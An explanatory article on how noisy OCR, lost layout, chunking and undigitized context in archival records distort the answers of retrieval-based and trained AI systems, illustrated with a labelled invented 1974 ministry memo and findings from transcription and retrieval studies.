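# How Noisy and Partially Digitized Institutional Records Distort AI System Behavior

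## How an institutional record reaches an AI system

An institutional record is a document that an organisation made or received in its work and kept as evidence of that work, such as a budget memo, court filing, land register or email. Governments, courts, companies and archives hold billions of these records, and many of the older ones survive only on paper or film. A language model, the kind of program that generates the text in a chatbot, can use a record only after people and software have turned it into digital text. Information can be lost or changed at each of the several steps in this conversion, and the resulting text usually doesn't show where this happened.

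Archives are moving large holdings through these steps. The US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) set a goal of putting 500 million pages online by 30 September 2026, and its *Digitization at the National Archives* mentions new partnerships with private companies as part of the plan. In London, The National Archives lists "Enabling our holdings for AI consumption and exploitation" among the aims of its strategy for 2025 to 2030.

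The holdings mix formats, often within a single folder. Twentieth-century records are commonly typescript on microfilm. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) tests transcription software on the Berrutti Archive in Uruguay, which has more than three million filmed pages, mainly from the military dictatorship of 1973–1985. Most of the pages are typed reports, often with handwriting added. Other collections are largely handwritten, such as the McCray papers used in *Lighthouse* (2026), an assistant for exploring civil rights archives. Ledgers and budgets present their content in tables. Most recent records were created as computer files, and NARA holds several billion of these in more than 700 format versions. The vast majority are email messages, which need no transcription because the files already contain their characters, but an export can still separate an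 email from its attachments or from the thread that explains it.

### An invented memo from 1974

Suppose that a works ministry sent out a one-page typed memo on 14 March 1974. (The ministry, the memo and everyone in it are invented.) The heading carries the ministry's name and a file number, RW/112. The memo goes to "Mr Burnell, Depot II" and sets out what each depot may spend on road repairs:

| Depot | 1973 | 1974 |
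|---|---|---|
| I | £20,000 | £22,000 |
| II | £31,000 | ~~£48,000~~ £36,000 |

Someone has crossed out £48,000 on a memo and typed £36,000 beside it. A pencilled note in the margin reads "Hold until Treasury agrees", and a Treasury letter explaining the cut is stapled to the memo.

Archivists distinguish between a record's provenance, authenticity and reliability. Provenance is where the record came from, who has held it since, and how it has been altered. A record is authentic if it is what it purports to be and nobody has tampered with it. It is reliable if it can be trusted as a statement of fact, so an authentic memo can still be unreliable if it contains a wrong sum.

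### From cabinet to image

Someone first has to choose which records to digitize. An AI system can't find a page that was left in the cabinet, and its search returns the same result as if the page had never existed. If the project digitizes the memos but not the correspondence, the Treasury letter is left out. US rules for permanent federal records are meant to prevent this. According to the eCFR, the online edition of the US Code of Federal Regulations, an agency must first identify gaps and missing records, and must preserve relationships between documents, such as papers stapled together in one folder. The rules cover paper and photographic prints but not microfilm.

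The record is then scanned. For modern typed pages, the same rules require at least 300 pixels per inch, and colour wherever it is needed to interpret the record. Staff must also check that related notes and envelopes were scanned. Many existing scans fall far short of this standard. The Berrutti images were scanned from film in pure black and white, with no greys, so every speck of dirt is as black as the type. A scan like this would probably erase the pencil note on the 1974 memo or reduce it to scattered dots, and the line through £48,000 could merge with the digits underneath.

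A poor scan matters more when the paper original is gone, because nobody can check a doubtful digit against it. According to the Federal Register (2023) notice that introduced the US rules, agencies digitize records so that they may dispose of the originals. Many commenters on the draft feared that agencies short of money would scan quickly and cheaply and then destroy the paper. NARA answered that an agency that does not meet the standards has no authority to dispose of anything, and that it had based the calibration and checking requirements partly on its own experience with microfilm. It also said that it would not directly oversee every project.

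### From image to text

Before software can transcribe a page, it has to find the text. This step, called layout analysis, divides the image into regions such as headings, paragraphs and tables, and puts them in reading order. When it fails on a page with columns, the output runs across from one column into the next. Marginal notes also cause errors. *FP-THD* (2026), a system for transcribing whole historical pages, sometimes garbles them and can miss one-word lines.

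Some omissions are deliberate. The transcription rules for *ATHAAR* (2026), a dataset of medieval Arabic manuscripts, exclude running headers and independent marginal notes. *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, wangdexian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set of 570 difficult business documents that also leaves out headers and footers as layout noise, with exceptions such as a line that names a data source. This is sensible if the aim is clean running text, but on the 1974 memo it could remove the ministry's name, the file number and the instruction to hold the money, from which a reader can tell where the page came from and whether anyone should act on it.

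Transcription then turns the image into characters. In traditional optical character recognition (OCR) software, a neural network assigns characters to the shapes along each line of type. The stages run in sequence, so any region that layout analysis skipped never reaches the network. A vision-language model instead takes the page image and a written instruction, and generates the transcript piece by piece, with each piece depending on both the image and the words generated so far. *Quid est VERITAS?* (2026) traces the shift to these models from platforms such as Transkribus, which needed hand-made transcripts and training. The dependence on earlier words helps with blurred passages, but it also allows the model to produce fluent text that is not on the page. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) contrasts this risk with character-by-character OCR.

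Traditional OCR makes its own kinds of mistakes. *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (Gómez Rey, Callejo and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen extraction methods on Spanish publications about the Visigothic kingdom and catalogued the errors. The Roman numeral II became the number 11, stray spaces split words, the dagger that marks a date of death became a letter t, and stains came out as strings of random characters. *Au-delà du CER et du WER* (Jaud, Hamdi and colleagues) adds the confusion of O with 0 and of "rn" with "m". On the memo, Burnell of Depot II turns into Bumell of Depot 11, and neither mistake looks like damage. A silent error is a transcription mistake or omission that reads fluently, so that nothing in the text reveals it.

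Software can also return no text at all. A PDF may have a hidden text layer behind the page image, and some tools only copy that layer. When Gómez Rey and colleagues gave two such tools scans without a text layer, the tools returned empty output, which an automated workflow could easily have passed along as finished. The *Lighthouse* collection includes a printed document with a two-word transcript.

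The ruled line through £48,000 is a harder case, because OCR can get every character right and still ruin the figure. Sun and colleagues show a contract in which someone had struck out a 90-day deadline and replaced it with 60 days. The OCR text ran "ninety (90) sixty (60) days", and the language model that worked from it blamed "drafting errors". The bottom of the memo's table could come out like this:

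> 11 £31,000 £48,000 £36,000

That is three sums for two years. Anyone matching them to the columns from left to right would give 1974 the cancelled figure.

*OCR Hinders RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorts such damage into two kinds. Semantic noise consists of transcription errors that change what the text says, such as 11 for II. Formatting noise consists of differences in markup or layout that leave the wording intact, such as the same table written in HTML or in Markdown, and the paper treats it as irrelevant to meaning. The struck-out sum fits neither kind very well, because losing the line alters only the formatting but changes what the ministry appears to have decided.

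### Counting the errors

The usual measure of transcription quality is the character error rate (CER). It compares the transcript with a correct text made by hand and counts the smallest number of single-character changes that separate them:

$$\text{CER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here S is the number of characters substituted, D the number deleted, I the number inserted, and N the number of characters in the correct text. The word error rate (WER) uses the same formula but counts words instead of characters.

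The correct text of one short line in the memo is "Mr Burnell, Depot II", which has 20 characters, including the spaces and comma. Suppose the OCR output is "Mr Bumell, De pot 11".

- Turning "rn" into "m" takes one substitution and one deletion.
- The stray space inside "Depot" is one insertion.
- Turning "II" into "11" takes two substitutions.

So S = 3, D = 1 and I = 1, and the CER is 5/20, or 25%. The correct line has four words. "Burnell," and "II" are both wrong, and "Depot" has become two words, which counts as one substitution and one insertion. That makes four errors in four words, so the WER is 100%, even though "Mr" is correct.

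Both measures give every mistake the same weight, even though the space in "De pot" would hardly trouble a reader and misreading II as 11 points to a different depot. Both rates can also exceed 100%, because software can insert any amount of text. Researchers often report accuracy, calculated as 1 − CER. Gómez Rey and colleagues recorded an accuracy of −153.6% for one vision-language model on poor scans, or roughly two and a half character errors for every character in the correct text.

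### Chunks and indexes

The memo is now a piece of text, probably one page in a long file. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a document store and a language model answers from the passages found. Software first cuts each document into passages called chunks and indexes each one separately. Chunk sizes vary a good deal. Zhang and colleagues used a default chunk size of 1,024, about one page of their material, with no overlap between chunks. Sun and colleagues allowed at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) and cut only at boundaries in the document's structure, to keep tables and sections whole.

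A badly placed cut between chunks separates related details even when the transcript is perfect. If the cut falls below the memo's heading, the ministry, date and file number go into one chunk and the sums into the next. If it falls inside the table, the last row loses the column headings that tie each sum to a year. The index can repair some of this damage by storing the file number and page with every chunk, provided that earlier steps preserved those details.

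### Why a misspelled name can break a search

During retrieval, the system matches a user's question against the indexed text. Names matter a great deal at this step. Jaud and colleagues cite an estimate that about 80% of queries in Gallica, the digital library of the French national library, contain at least one name. *Impact of OCR errors on the use of digital libraries* reports that Gallica holds more than 100 million OCR documents and receives 80 million searches a year.

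Keyword retrieval works from a list of every word in the collection, with a note of which chunks contain it. The standard scoring method, BM25, adds up a contribution from each word in the question. A word contributes more if it is rare in the collection, and nothing at all to a chunk that lacks it. The weight for rarity is roughly

$$\ln\left(\frac{\text{chunks in the collection}}{\text{chunks containing the word}}\right)$$

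If 10,000 chunks in a collection of a million contain "depot" and ten contain "Burnell", the weight of "depot" is about 4.6 and that of "Burnell" about 11.5. A search for "Burnell depot" matches only "depot" in the memo's chunk, because the name appears there as "Bumell". The chunk loses more than two thirds of the available weight and drops among thousands of other chunks about depots. Fuzzy search, which accepts words within a set number of character changes, would find "Bumell" if it allowed two changes, but it would also return "Bunnell", "Purnell" and "Burnett".

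Embedding retrieval does not compare words directly. A neural network converts each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, and training arranges these so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The question becomes a vector too, and the system ranks chunks by the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

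Vector search finds passages that share no words with the question, so a query about "highway maintenance" can reach a memo on road repairs. But a surname has little meaning for the vector to capture. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) gives the examples of "OKC", whose vector lies near that of "Oklahoma City", and the typo "Montegomery", whose vector need not lie near that of "Montgomery". A search on short runs of letters easily matches the typo but misses the abbreviation.

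The effect of a misspelling depends heavily on how the network splits unfamiliar words into smaller pieces. *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings* (2022) attributes some of the tolerance for typos to pieces that survive the misspelling. "Burnell" and "Bumell" might share only the piece "ell". The rest of the chunk may not help either, since similar documents get similar vectors. *Index Light, Reason Deep* (2026) describes this problem with engineering drawings of several bridges, whose pages have such similar vectors that only an exact identifier tells them apart. A ministry's depot memos would have the same problem.

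Jaud and colleagues measured how OCR errors affect standard keyword, embedding and fuzzy search. They ran 400 queries over some 40,700 short reference entries, and corrupted either the names or the other words with common OCR confusions. With one character error in every name, the ranking score fell by 63% for keyword search, 45% for embedding search and 15% for fuzzy search. When the errors were in all the other words instead, the keyword search score fell by 25%. At up to five errors per name, fuzzy search lost its advantage. The errors were artificial, and the scores for clean text differed slightly between runs that should have matched, so small differences mean little, but the difference between names and other words is large.

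Search tolerates more transcription errors when the query is longer. *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?* (2026), a study of search in transcribed Greek papyri, found that queries of 10 to 12 letters tolerated a character error rate (CER) of 20%, while those of three to six letters tolerated only 3%. Exact search on the noisy text returned mostly correct matches but missed many others. A historian who searches for Burnell may therefore get genuine results and have no reason to suspect that others are missing.

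The best search method for a given collection is hard to predict. *Parser, Chunking, and Embedding Interactions in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared keyword and embedding search on four Indian government documents, and each did better on two. Many systems combine methods or add a second pass that reorders the results, though reordering cannot recover a chunk that the first search missed. The system in *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* (2026), for example, fetches a broad set of candidates by embedding and then reorders them with a slower, more accurate model.

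### The answer

In the last step, the system gives a language model the question and the retrieved chunks, and the model writes a reply. Errors in the chunks tend to carry over into the reply. *MultiOCR-QA* (2025) reports a German answer that names a "Bürgermeistet" Mousson, copying a misread "Bürgermeister" (mayor) from the source. Gómez Rey and colleagues give a worse example, because the error looks less odd. Asked whom the Visigothic king Witérico deposed, a system replied "Liuva 11" instead of "Liuva II".

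Given the invented memo, an AI system might plausibly answer that the ministry gave Depot 11 £48,000 for road repairs in 1974. This answer is fluent and based on a real page, but it names the wrong depot, gives the sum that somebody crossed out, and omits the instruction to hold the money. A low OCR error rate gives limited protection, since Sun and colleagues found weak answers on some documents that OCR had transcribed well.

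### Text that goes into training

In the process so far, the system fetches text at the moment someone asks a question. Records also enter models through training, which happens earlier and leaves no document store behind. In pretraining, a developer shows a model an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so as to make each next token more probable given the ones before it. Formally, training reduces

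$$-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position t. If the text contains "Mr Bumell, Depot 11", the adjustment makes "11" slightly more likely after "Mr Bumell, Depot". The formula has no term for whether the memo really had those characters on it. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen body of text, such as the transcripts of one archive.

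Developers usually clean the text first, which also affects which records are kept. *Lighthouse* dropped records with no transcript, duplicate text or too little recognizable language. It then corrected recurring misreadings using a vocabulary drawn from the archive's titles and descriptions and from Wikipedia articles on Southern and civil rights history. These steps are reasonable, but the filter removes the records that OCR handled worst, and a spelling corrector may well change an unusual surname into a more common word.

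The two routes differ most when somebody notices a mistake. A retrieval system can log which chunks it gave the model for each answer. If the chunk kept its file and page number, a reader can open the scan, see the line through £48,000, correct the transcript and have the page indexed again. Training keeps no such link. The memo's effect is a tiny change spread across parameters that millions of other documents also altered, so a wrong statement from the model usually can't be traced to a page. A developer who kept the training text could search it for a string as odd as "Bumell", but a search for "Depot 11" might return many unrelated documents. Correcting the source file afterwards doesn't change the finished model, which would need more training, and even that might not remove the error.

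## The main views on what goes wrong and what would fix it

Researchers, archivists and historians broadly agree that information is lost before records reach an AI system. They disagree about which loss does the most damage, and therefore where an institution should spend its money. Some consider transcription errors the main problem. Others think large models handle poor transcripts well enough that cleaning the text helps little. Some historians worry more about missing context and undigitized records. Still others want AI systems to adopt the methods archivists use to decide whether to trust a record. These positions overlap considerably, and several papers provide evidence for more than one.

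### Better reading of the page

The argument for putting transcription first is that, in most systems, every later step works only from the text, not the original page, and so cannot recover a figure that the software misread. Gómez Rey and colleagues judge that no existing tool reliably digitizes complex historical pages.

The best evidence for this view is probably a controlled comparison in *Retrieval or Representation?* (Asenov, Goldwater and colleagues, 2026). Keyword search does badly on documents with complicated layouts, and researchers had tended to blame its crude matching of words. The paper kept the search method the same and changed only the text being searched. With better transcription and some language-specific handling of word forms, the right page appeared among the first five results up to 8.9 percentage points more often, averaged across languages. On pages full of figures,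 the gain reached 31.1 points, but much of that came from short model-written descriptions of the figures, which go beyond reading the page in the strict sense.

Ordinary OCR also leaves a lot of room for improvement. *Found but Not Read* (2026) tested a vision-language model that answered questions about long documents from page images. Adding OCR text from the same pages raised accuracy by 13 to 16 percentage points, and adding the exact text stored in the files raised it by about twice as much. OCR errors can lower performance more with old print. In *Detecting Latin in Historical Books with Large Language Models* (2025), text-only models looking for Latin passages in eighteenth-century books scored more than 14 points lower with raw OCR than with corrected text.

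The remedy is to transcribe again with better software or have a language model correct the existing text. Konstantinidis and colleagues tried the second approach in *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems*, using 94 snippets of Swiss newspapers that they had transcribed by hand. Their best setup cut the character error rate of one commercial OCR service from 2.90% to 1.53%. If similar gains hold for other collections, a library could improve its text without handling the originals again.

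### Models that read through the noise

Ordinary language is redundant, so a reader can often guess a damaged letter from its neighbours. *OCR Error Post-Correction with LLMs in Historical Documents* (2025) prints two samples of eighteenth-century text that show how far this guessing can go. In the sample with a character error rate of 4%, a work of art "loses half it's value, if the gneralfcope of it be not obvio',s". Most people can easily recover "general scope" and "obvious". The sample at 19% starts "bke up at Sx in the Mo.r aig", which might describe someone waking at six in the morning, but the text soon becomes unreadable.

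Large models seem to make the same sort of repair. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) scrambled the letters within words and broke the text into single characters, so the models no longer received the word pieces familiar from their training, yet they still tolerated high levels of noise. Similarly, in a study of training, *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) found that a small model's prediction loss rose by only about 1% when random tokens made up a fifth of its training text.

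Konstantinidis and colleagues think that correcting the text matters for preservation, but is less essential if an archive only wants to answer questions by RAG, because the model can often compensate for errors. With ten retrieved passages, their full system scored 65.9% for correct answers on corrected text and 63.6% on raw text. But the raw text was already good. On the hand-transcribed snippets, the same OCR software had a character error rate of 3.66%, and correction by the same model reduced it only to 2.94%. The test therefore gives little guidance on pages nearly as bad as the 19% sample.

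Cleaning can also do harm, which supports this view. One of the smaller models that Konstantinidis and colleagues tried as a corrector raised the CER of that OCR software from 3.66% to 4.80%, because it tended to add text of its own. Filters can also flag text that isn't damaged. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which presents a Tamil language model, describes a score for detecting garbled text that flagged 29% of the classical works in one collection, though they were perfectly readable. The score relied on modern vocabulary, so it counted old words as errors.

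Critics reply that how well models tolerate noise depends heavily on the task. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) found that typos worsened the performance of every model it tested, including larger ones. Noise of 10% barely affected one model family's performance when the task was to judge whether one sentence followed from another. The same family's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from about 40% on clean text to about 27% at 70% noise. *MultiOCR-QA* also found that answers got worse on noisy historical text in English, French and German.

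The kind of damage also matters. In the business documents that Sun and colleagues tested, watermarks lowered the OCR score to 80.5%, but the answers still scored 90.2%. For historical books with unusual reading orders, the OCR score was 42.8% and the answers scored only 50.2%. A model can apparently infer an obscured word if the sentences around it are in order, but it has much less usable context when the order itself is wrong.

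### Missing context and the lure of "instant history"

Even a perfect transcript of the invented 1974 memo, including the line through £48,000, would leave some questions unanswered. An assistant could accurately cite the memo for the £36,000 limit that the ministry set on Depot II's road repairs. But it couldn't explain the cut if nobody had scanned the Treasury letter, and it couldn't tell from a spending limit what the depot actually spent.

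Finola Finn, who works on digital history, and Donal Khosrowi, who works on the philosophy of science, set out this argument at length in *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of 'instant history'*. They discuss the chat assistants that archives have begun to offer. Their examples include Archibot at the European Parliament's archives, which runs on Anthropic's Claude, and similar tools at the National Library of Luxembourg and at NARA, where the tool is a pilot. All of them use RAG.

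Finn and Khosrowi accept these tools as finding aids. An assistant can bring together documents on one theme that share no keywords or catalogue tags, which an older search would miss. They object when the tools move from finding documents to explaining the past. The European Parliament's page had instructions to type a search and, on the next line, to enter a question. The Luxembourg library's assistant invited requests such as "summarise what happened on 1 January 1944", and a NARA demonstration included the question of how the assassination of President Kennedy affected the Cold War. The assistants respond with what looks like a short piece of history with references.

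A historian goes through more steps to produce such an account. According to Finn and Khosrowi, historians read widely and sometimes find useful material by accident. They select sources by criteria they can state, and decide which deserve prominence. They practise source criticism, asking who made a source, for what purpose and with what biases. They put each document in context, separate the layers of information in it, and test their conclusions against other people's research.

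The assistant skips or skims most of this because it writes its report straight from a few passages. For the European Parliament, Finn and Khosrowi report that the assistant draws on at most ten documents per answer, taken from 75,000 quality-checked files out of 1.5 million. By those figures, it can reach only about 5% of the files, however good its search is.

References don't solve the problem. A citation lets a reader confirm that a document contains a statement, but the document may be unreliable. Even dry administrative papers can reflect what an institution wanted to show and preserve. Citations also don't show which documents the search passed over, and users can't easily learn why the system used one document rather than another. Digitization may have removed a change of ink or handwriting that would have altered a historian's reading. None of this is visible in the answer, which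 reads as a single smooth account, and rewording the question may produce a different account. Finn and Khosrowi are unsure how much a disclaimer helps, because someone new to the subject may well not notice an error.

Finn and Khosrowi's remedies mostly concern labelling and design. They propose that archives tell users how many documents an answer draws on and what kinds of document the index covers. Archives should also separate requests to find material from requests to interpret it, and perhaps call the output a "document synthesis" instead of an answer. Researchers should be able to download their chats so they can document how the assistant shaped their work. Finn and Khosrowi also suggest that a chatbot may be the wrong format.

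They consider the objection that people misread sources long before chatbots existed. They reply that the assistants aggravate an old problem by being more opaque and, for now, more prone to error than the experts whose role they take over. Better models would weaken the point about errors, but they would still lack the unscanned files. The evidence about users is thin and consists largely of comments on social media, including one on LinkedIn that praised Archibot for making history available in a way that is "not intermediated, is not filtered, not opinionated". These comments show that the misunderstanding exists, but not how common it is. They also concede in a footnote that dates and basic facts, such as who attended an event, are more robust than the rest.

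Defenders of the assistants argue that most people's alternative is poor keyword search, not help from a historian. Konstantinidis and colleagues describe digitized archives as underused because keyword search fails when spellings have changed or users don't know the vocabulary of the period. Their system responds in about 1.3 seconds and shows the documents behind each answer. Every indexed passage carries its page number and exact position on the scan, so readers can check it against the original. They also argue that useful search doesn't always need perfect, hand-corrected text, which matters to libraries that can't afford to produce it.

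This reply works well for simple questions. For a sample query about when the Swiss canton of Vaud became independent, the system finds the date, 24 January 1798, in a newspaper. For another, about the years in which a winegrowers' festival took place between 1900 and 1970, it collects 1905, 1927 and 1955 from several issues. Finn and Khosrowi's footnote exempts facts of this kind. But the list of festivals can only be as complete as the set of issues that the search returned, and a reader could not tell from the answer if a festival were missing. The two sides hardly disagree about access, but they do disagree about whether software should write the account as well as find the sources.

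### Archives as a model

Archivists often can't check what a record says against the events, so they examine its provenance. Good provenance helps a reader decide how far to rely on a record, even if the text is damaged. People who take archives as a model want AI systems to keep this information attached to the text and use it.

*Lessons from Archives* (2019, formally published in 2020), by Eun Seo Jo and Timnit Gebru, is an influential early proposal of this kind. Jo and Gebru trace many problems of fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning to decisions about how developers collect and label data, a stage developers had paid little attention to compared with model design. They proposed making data collection a specialism with its own institutions and procedures. For data about people and their cultures, they thought it could borrow from archives, which have long gathered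 such material. They grouped the lessons under five headings: consent, inclusivity, power, transparency, and ethics and privacy.

Jo and Gebru propose that developers decide what to collect before they collect it. Developers who copy text from the web in bulk take whatever is easy to get and filter it afterwards, while an archive normally decides first what it exists to collect and judges each acquisition against that purpose. They recommend an appraisal flow, in which staff assess a possible source in stages before accepting it, and process records, which document what the staff decided and did. Process records are close to what archivists now call paradata, the documentation of the tools, settings and people involved in processing a record.

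Jo and Gebru acknowledge that such methods are expensive and hard to apply at the scale of machine learning. Their aim was to get developers to build fairer datasets, not to establish whether a scanned memo is authentic or whether a chatbot has relied on a cancelled figure. For those questions, people who share their outlook can turn to other archival work, such as InterPARES, an international research project on keeping digital records authentic.

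The best version of the proposal assumes only that archivists have worked out ways of recording what they hold, where it came from and why they kept it, and that many developers of AI systems have not. This can be true even though archives are not neutral or complete either, and archivists have argued for decades about what provenance can establish.

### Where the views fit together

Most of these ideas are compatible. A ministry's archive could transcribe its memos again, scan the correspondence that belongs with them, and keep the file number attached to both. If some noise is tolerable, the case for wider coverage is stronger, because an archive could spend what it saves on correcting text on scanning more files. Archival methods would supply part of what Finn and Khosrowi ask for, such as a description of where a page belongs and what is missing around it, but they can't recover the missing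 material.

The sharpest disagreement is over whether to improve transcription or tolerate noise, and much of it can be resolved by considering which characters are wrong. A model can use the rest of the sentence to correct "gneral" to "general", but it probably can't recover the file number RW/112 if the OCR output has RW/172, because both are equally plausible. Names, dates and reference numbers have little redundancy, and archivists need them to trace records. An institution that accepts some noise in running text therefore still has good reason to check these details carefully.

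A second conflict concerns silent repair, where a model turns damaged text into smooth modern prose without marking the changes. This suits readers who want the gist, but archivists want to know which words were on the page and which the model supplied.

### The disputed questions

Five questions remain open, and research can answer at least part of each.

The most basic question is whether character accuracy predicts the quality of answers. Sun and colleagues found large gaps in both directions. On documents where colours or crossings-out carry meaning, the OCR score was 82.9% and the answer score was 52.8%. On tables that run across pages, the scores were 40.7% and 63.8%. In *Found but Not Read*, OCR text helped more when more of the relevant evidence came through intact. This suggests that where errors occur may matter more than how many there are, in which case an archive can't choose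 its software by error rate alone.

Researchers also disagree about whether new transcription models remove errors or make them harder to notice. These models often have much lower error rates than older software, but a transcript with half as many errors could still mislead more people if most of the remaining errors look like correct text. Measuring the character error rate (CER) doesn't resolve the disagreement, because it counts obvious errors and hard-to-notice ones equally.

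The answer to the dispute about training depends on what kind of noise the training text contains. Ru and colleagues used random tokens, which look nothing like language, whereas OCR errors often resemble it. *Agaram 2.5B* reports that none of its filtering rules catches an error that turns one valid Tamil word into another. The same problem affects estimates of how much noise there is. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a collection of Polish texts from before 1918, estimates that 1.57% of the words in its scanned part are corrupted. Its detectors look for visible oddities, such as a digit joined to a letter or a long word without vowels, so they would miss a misreading that happens to form another Polish word. The project removes bad lines but keeps the documents, because no document is mostly noise and discarding whole ones would lose a lot of good text.

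If the page that would answer a question isn't in the index, a system should decline to answer or at least warn the user. It may instead answer from the most similar record it has, such as an earlier version of the same memo. Tests often include few questions of this kind. For example, only five of the 384 queries that Konstantinidis and colleagues wrote were deliberately unanswerable. It is also unclear how a system could distinguish a record that never existed from one that nobody scanned, unless someone had documented the gap.

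The last question is whether provenance information is worth the work of producing it. A file number or custody history helps only if the model uses it or the reader looks at it, and neither is guaranteed. At one minute per page, having people check the 500 million pages NARA aims to put online would take more than eight million hours, or over 4,500 people working full time for a year. Any practical scheme would therefore have to automate most of the work, check only a sample, or reserve close checking for the most important records.

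## Whether character accuracy predicts correct answers

An archive comparing transcription software usually has only one measure, the character error rate (CER). The CER is a good guide only if an AI system's answers get steadily worse as it rises. Experiments going back to the 1990s suggest that this is roughly true when the task is to find a document about a subject, but it is much less true when the answer depends on one name, one number or a crossed-out word.

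### The redundancy argument

The argument for tolerating OCR errors starts from repetition. Suppose that software misreads each character with probability e, and that each error is independent of the others. A seven-letter word then survives intact with probability

$$(1-e)^7$$

Burnell, the name on the invented 1974 memo, has seven letters. The chance that all seven are correct is 87% at a character error rate of 2%, 70% at 5% and 48% at 10%. If the name appears only once, an exact search for it fails three times in ten at the 5% rate.

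Long documents repeat their main words, and a search may need only one good copy to find the document. If a seven-letter word appears k times, the probability that at least one copy survives is

$$1-\left(1-(1-e)^7\right)^k$$

| CER | Word appears once | Three times | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 87% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 5% | 70% | 97% | over 99% |
| 10% | 48% | 86% | 96% |
| 20% | 21% | 51% | 69% |

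At a character error rate of 10%, a report that uses the word "repairs" five times is still easy to find, but a search for the name Burnell fails more than half the time if the report mentions it only once. Most questions also contain several words, and a search engine can rank a document using whichever ones were transcribed correctly.

Real errors are not independent. Stains and folds concentrate the damage in a few lines, so the rest of the page may be cleaner than the average suggests. But software tends to repeat a mistake wherever the same shape appears. If it reads "rn" as "m" throughout a file, all five copies of Burnell become Bumell, and having five copies does not make a correct one more likely.

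Early experiments supported the argument. Taghva, Borsack and colleagues (1994), in *The effects of noisy data on text retrieval*, ran the same queries on an OCR database of scientific documents and on a version that was 99.8% correct, and found an insignificant difference in the results. Scientific papers suit the argument well because they often repeat their technical terms.

### A search test on the Federal Register

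A harder test came in 1996 at TREC-5, one of a series of conferences where research groups run their search systems on the same documents and queries. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) prepared three versions of the 1994 Federal Register, the government's daily record of rules and notices. The first came from the printer's typesetting files and served as the correct text. The second came from scanning the printed pages and running OCR, and had an estimated CER of 5%. For the third, NIST lowered the resolution of the page images and ran OCR again, which raised the estimated CER to 20%.

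*The TREC-5 Confusion Track* (Kantor and Voorhees, 2000) describes a task in which each of 49 searches had a single target among about 55,600 documents. Examples in the NIST conference proceedings include searches for theft data on the Chevrolet Corsica and for the dismissal of a lawsuit involving Adventist Health Systems. The organisers chose such searches because OCR errors do the most harm to rare words, such as proper nouns and technical terms, which people use to find a particular document.

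Five groups took part, and four of them submitted results for the text with 20% errors. They differed mainly in how far they tried to work out what the page had originally said:

- Rutgers University accepted the damaged text and searched it with wildcards, so that "cat" would also match "c.t" with up to two characters in place of the dot. It found about 20 of the 49 documents early on and then hardly any more.
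- George Mason University compared overlapping runs of four letters, some of which usually survive an error elsewhere in the word.
- The company Claritech replaced each string missing from its dictionary with the one word that made the whole sentence most probable.
- The Swiss Federal Institute of Technology looked for places in a document that nearly matched a search word and added up the estimated chances that each was a real occurrence. This did best at almost every point.

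In general, methods that estimated the original text did better than methods that used the corrupted text directly. The winning method also kept several possible readings, whereas Claritech chose one. But the winning method accepted a near match only if it differed by less than a fifth of the word's length, so it would not match Bumell to Burnell.

Voorhees (2005), in *Retrieving Noisy Text*, concluded from this track and a similar one on speech recordings that search systems can compensate for noise over a broad range of error rates. That is still a reasonable conclusion about search. In 1996, however, a person opened the document after the search found it, while in RAG a language model has to take the answer from the damaged text itself.

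### Five points lost to OCR

Zhang and colleagues built OHRBench, a benchmark that measures how OCR errors affect both search and answers. It has 8,561 page images from fields such as law, finance and newspapers, and 8,498 questions. GPT-4o wrote the questions from the correct text, and the researchers removed those that a model could answer without the documents. The correct answers average only 3.5 tokens. The benchmark scores each answer with F1, which compares its words with those of the correct answer and penalises both missing and extra words.

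With correct text, the whole system scored 36.1 out of 100. With the best OCR, from the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-72B, it scored 31.1, a drop of five points, or 14%. Even with correct text, the score was far from 100. The system gave the answering model only two chunks, and the scores are averages across small models.

The paper measures OCR quality by edit distance, which counts character changes much as CER does and was a rough guide to the final score. Qwen2.5-VL-72B had the lowest edit distance and the best answers. But two lower-ranked tools, GOT and Marker, had almost the same edit distance (0.27 and 0.28) and scored 24.6 and 29.5. That difference is as large as the one between the best OCR and perfect text.

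The average also combines very different losses. On questions about plain text, using the OCR tool MinerU lowered the system's score only from 45.0 to 41.4. On questions about charts, the score fell from 32.9 to 9.3, because MinerU does not read charts. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 19.0 on charts but only 8.8 on questions that required joining paragraphs in the right order, where MinerU scored 17.8. An archive of typed letters could therefore sensibly choose different software from an archive of annual reports.

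### Wrong words and changed layout

Zhang and colleagues then varied semantic noise and formatting noise separately. To produce semantic noise, they distorted page images with effects such as watermarks and thickened strokes, adjusting them until a second annotator could not tell the altered pages from naturally damaged ones. They then transcribed these pages with three OCR systems, so the errors came from real software. To produce formatting noise, they used rules to add, remove or convert markup in the correct text.

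They set the noise level by the share of questions whose supporting evidence no longer appeared at least 95% intact, because they had found that edit distance captured the damage poorly. This share is closer to what matters for answers, since an error elsewhere on the page doesn't affect the question.

When more than 60% of the questions had damaged evidence, severe semantic noise cut performance by nearly half for most search methods and models. Keyword search and embedding search both got steadily worse, so matching by meaning gave no special protection. Formatting noise barely affected questions about plain text, but on questions about tables, formulas and charts it lowered retrieval by up to 12.7% and answer quality by up to 9.1%.

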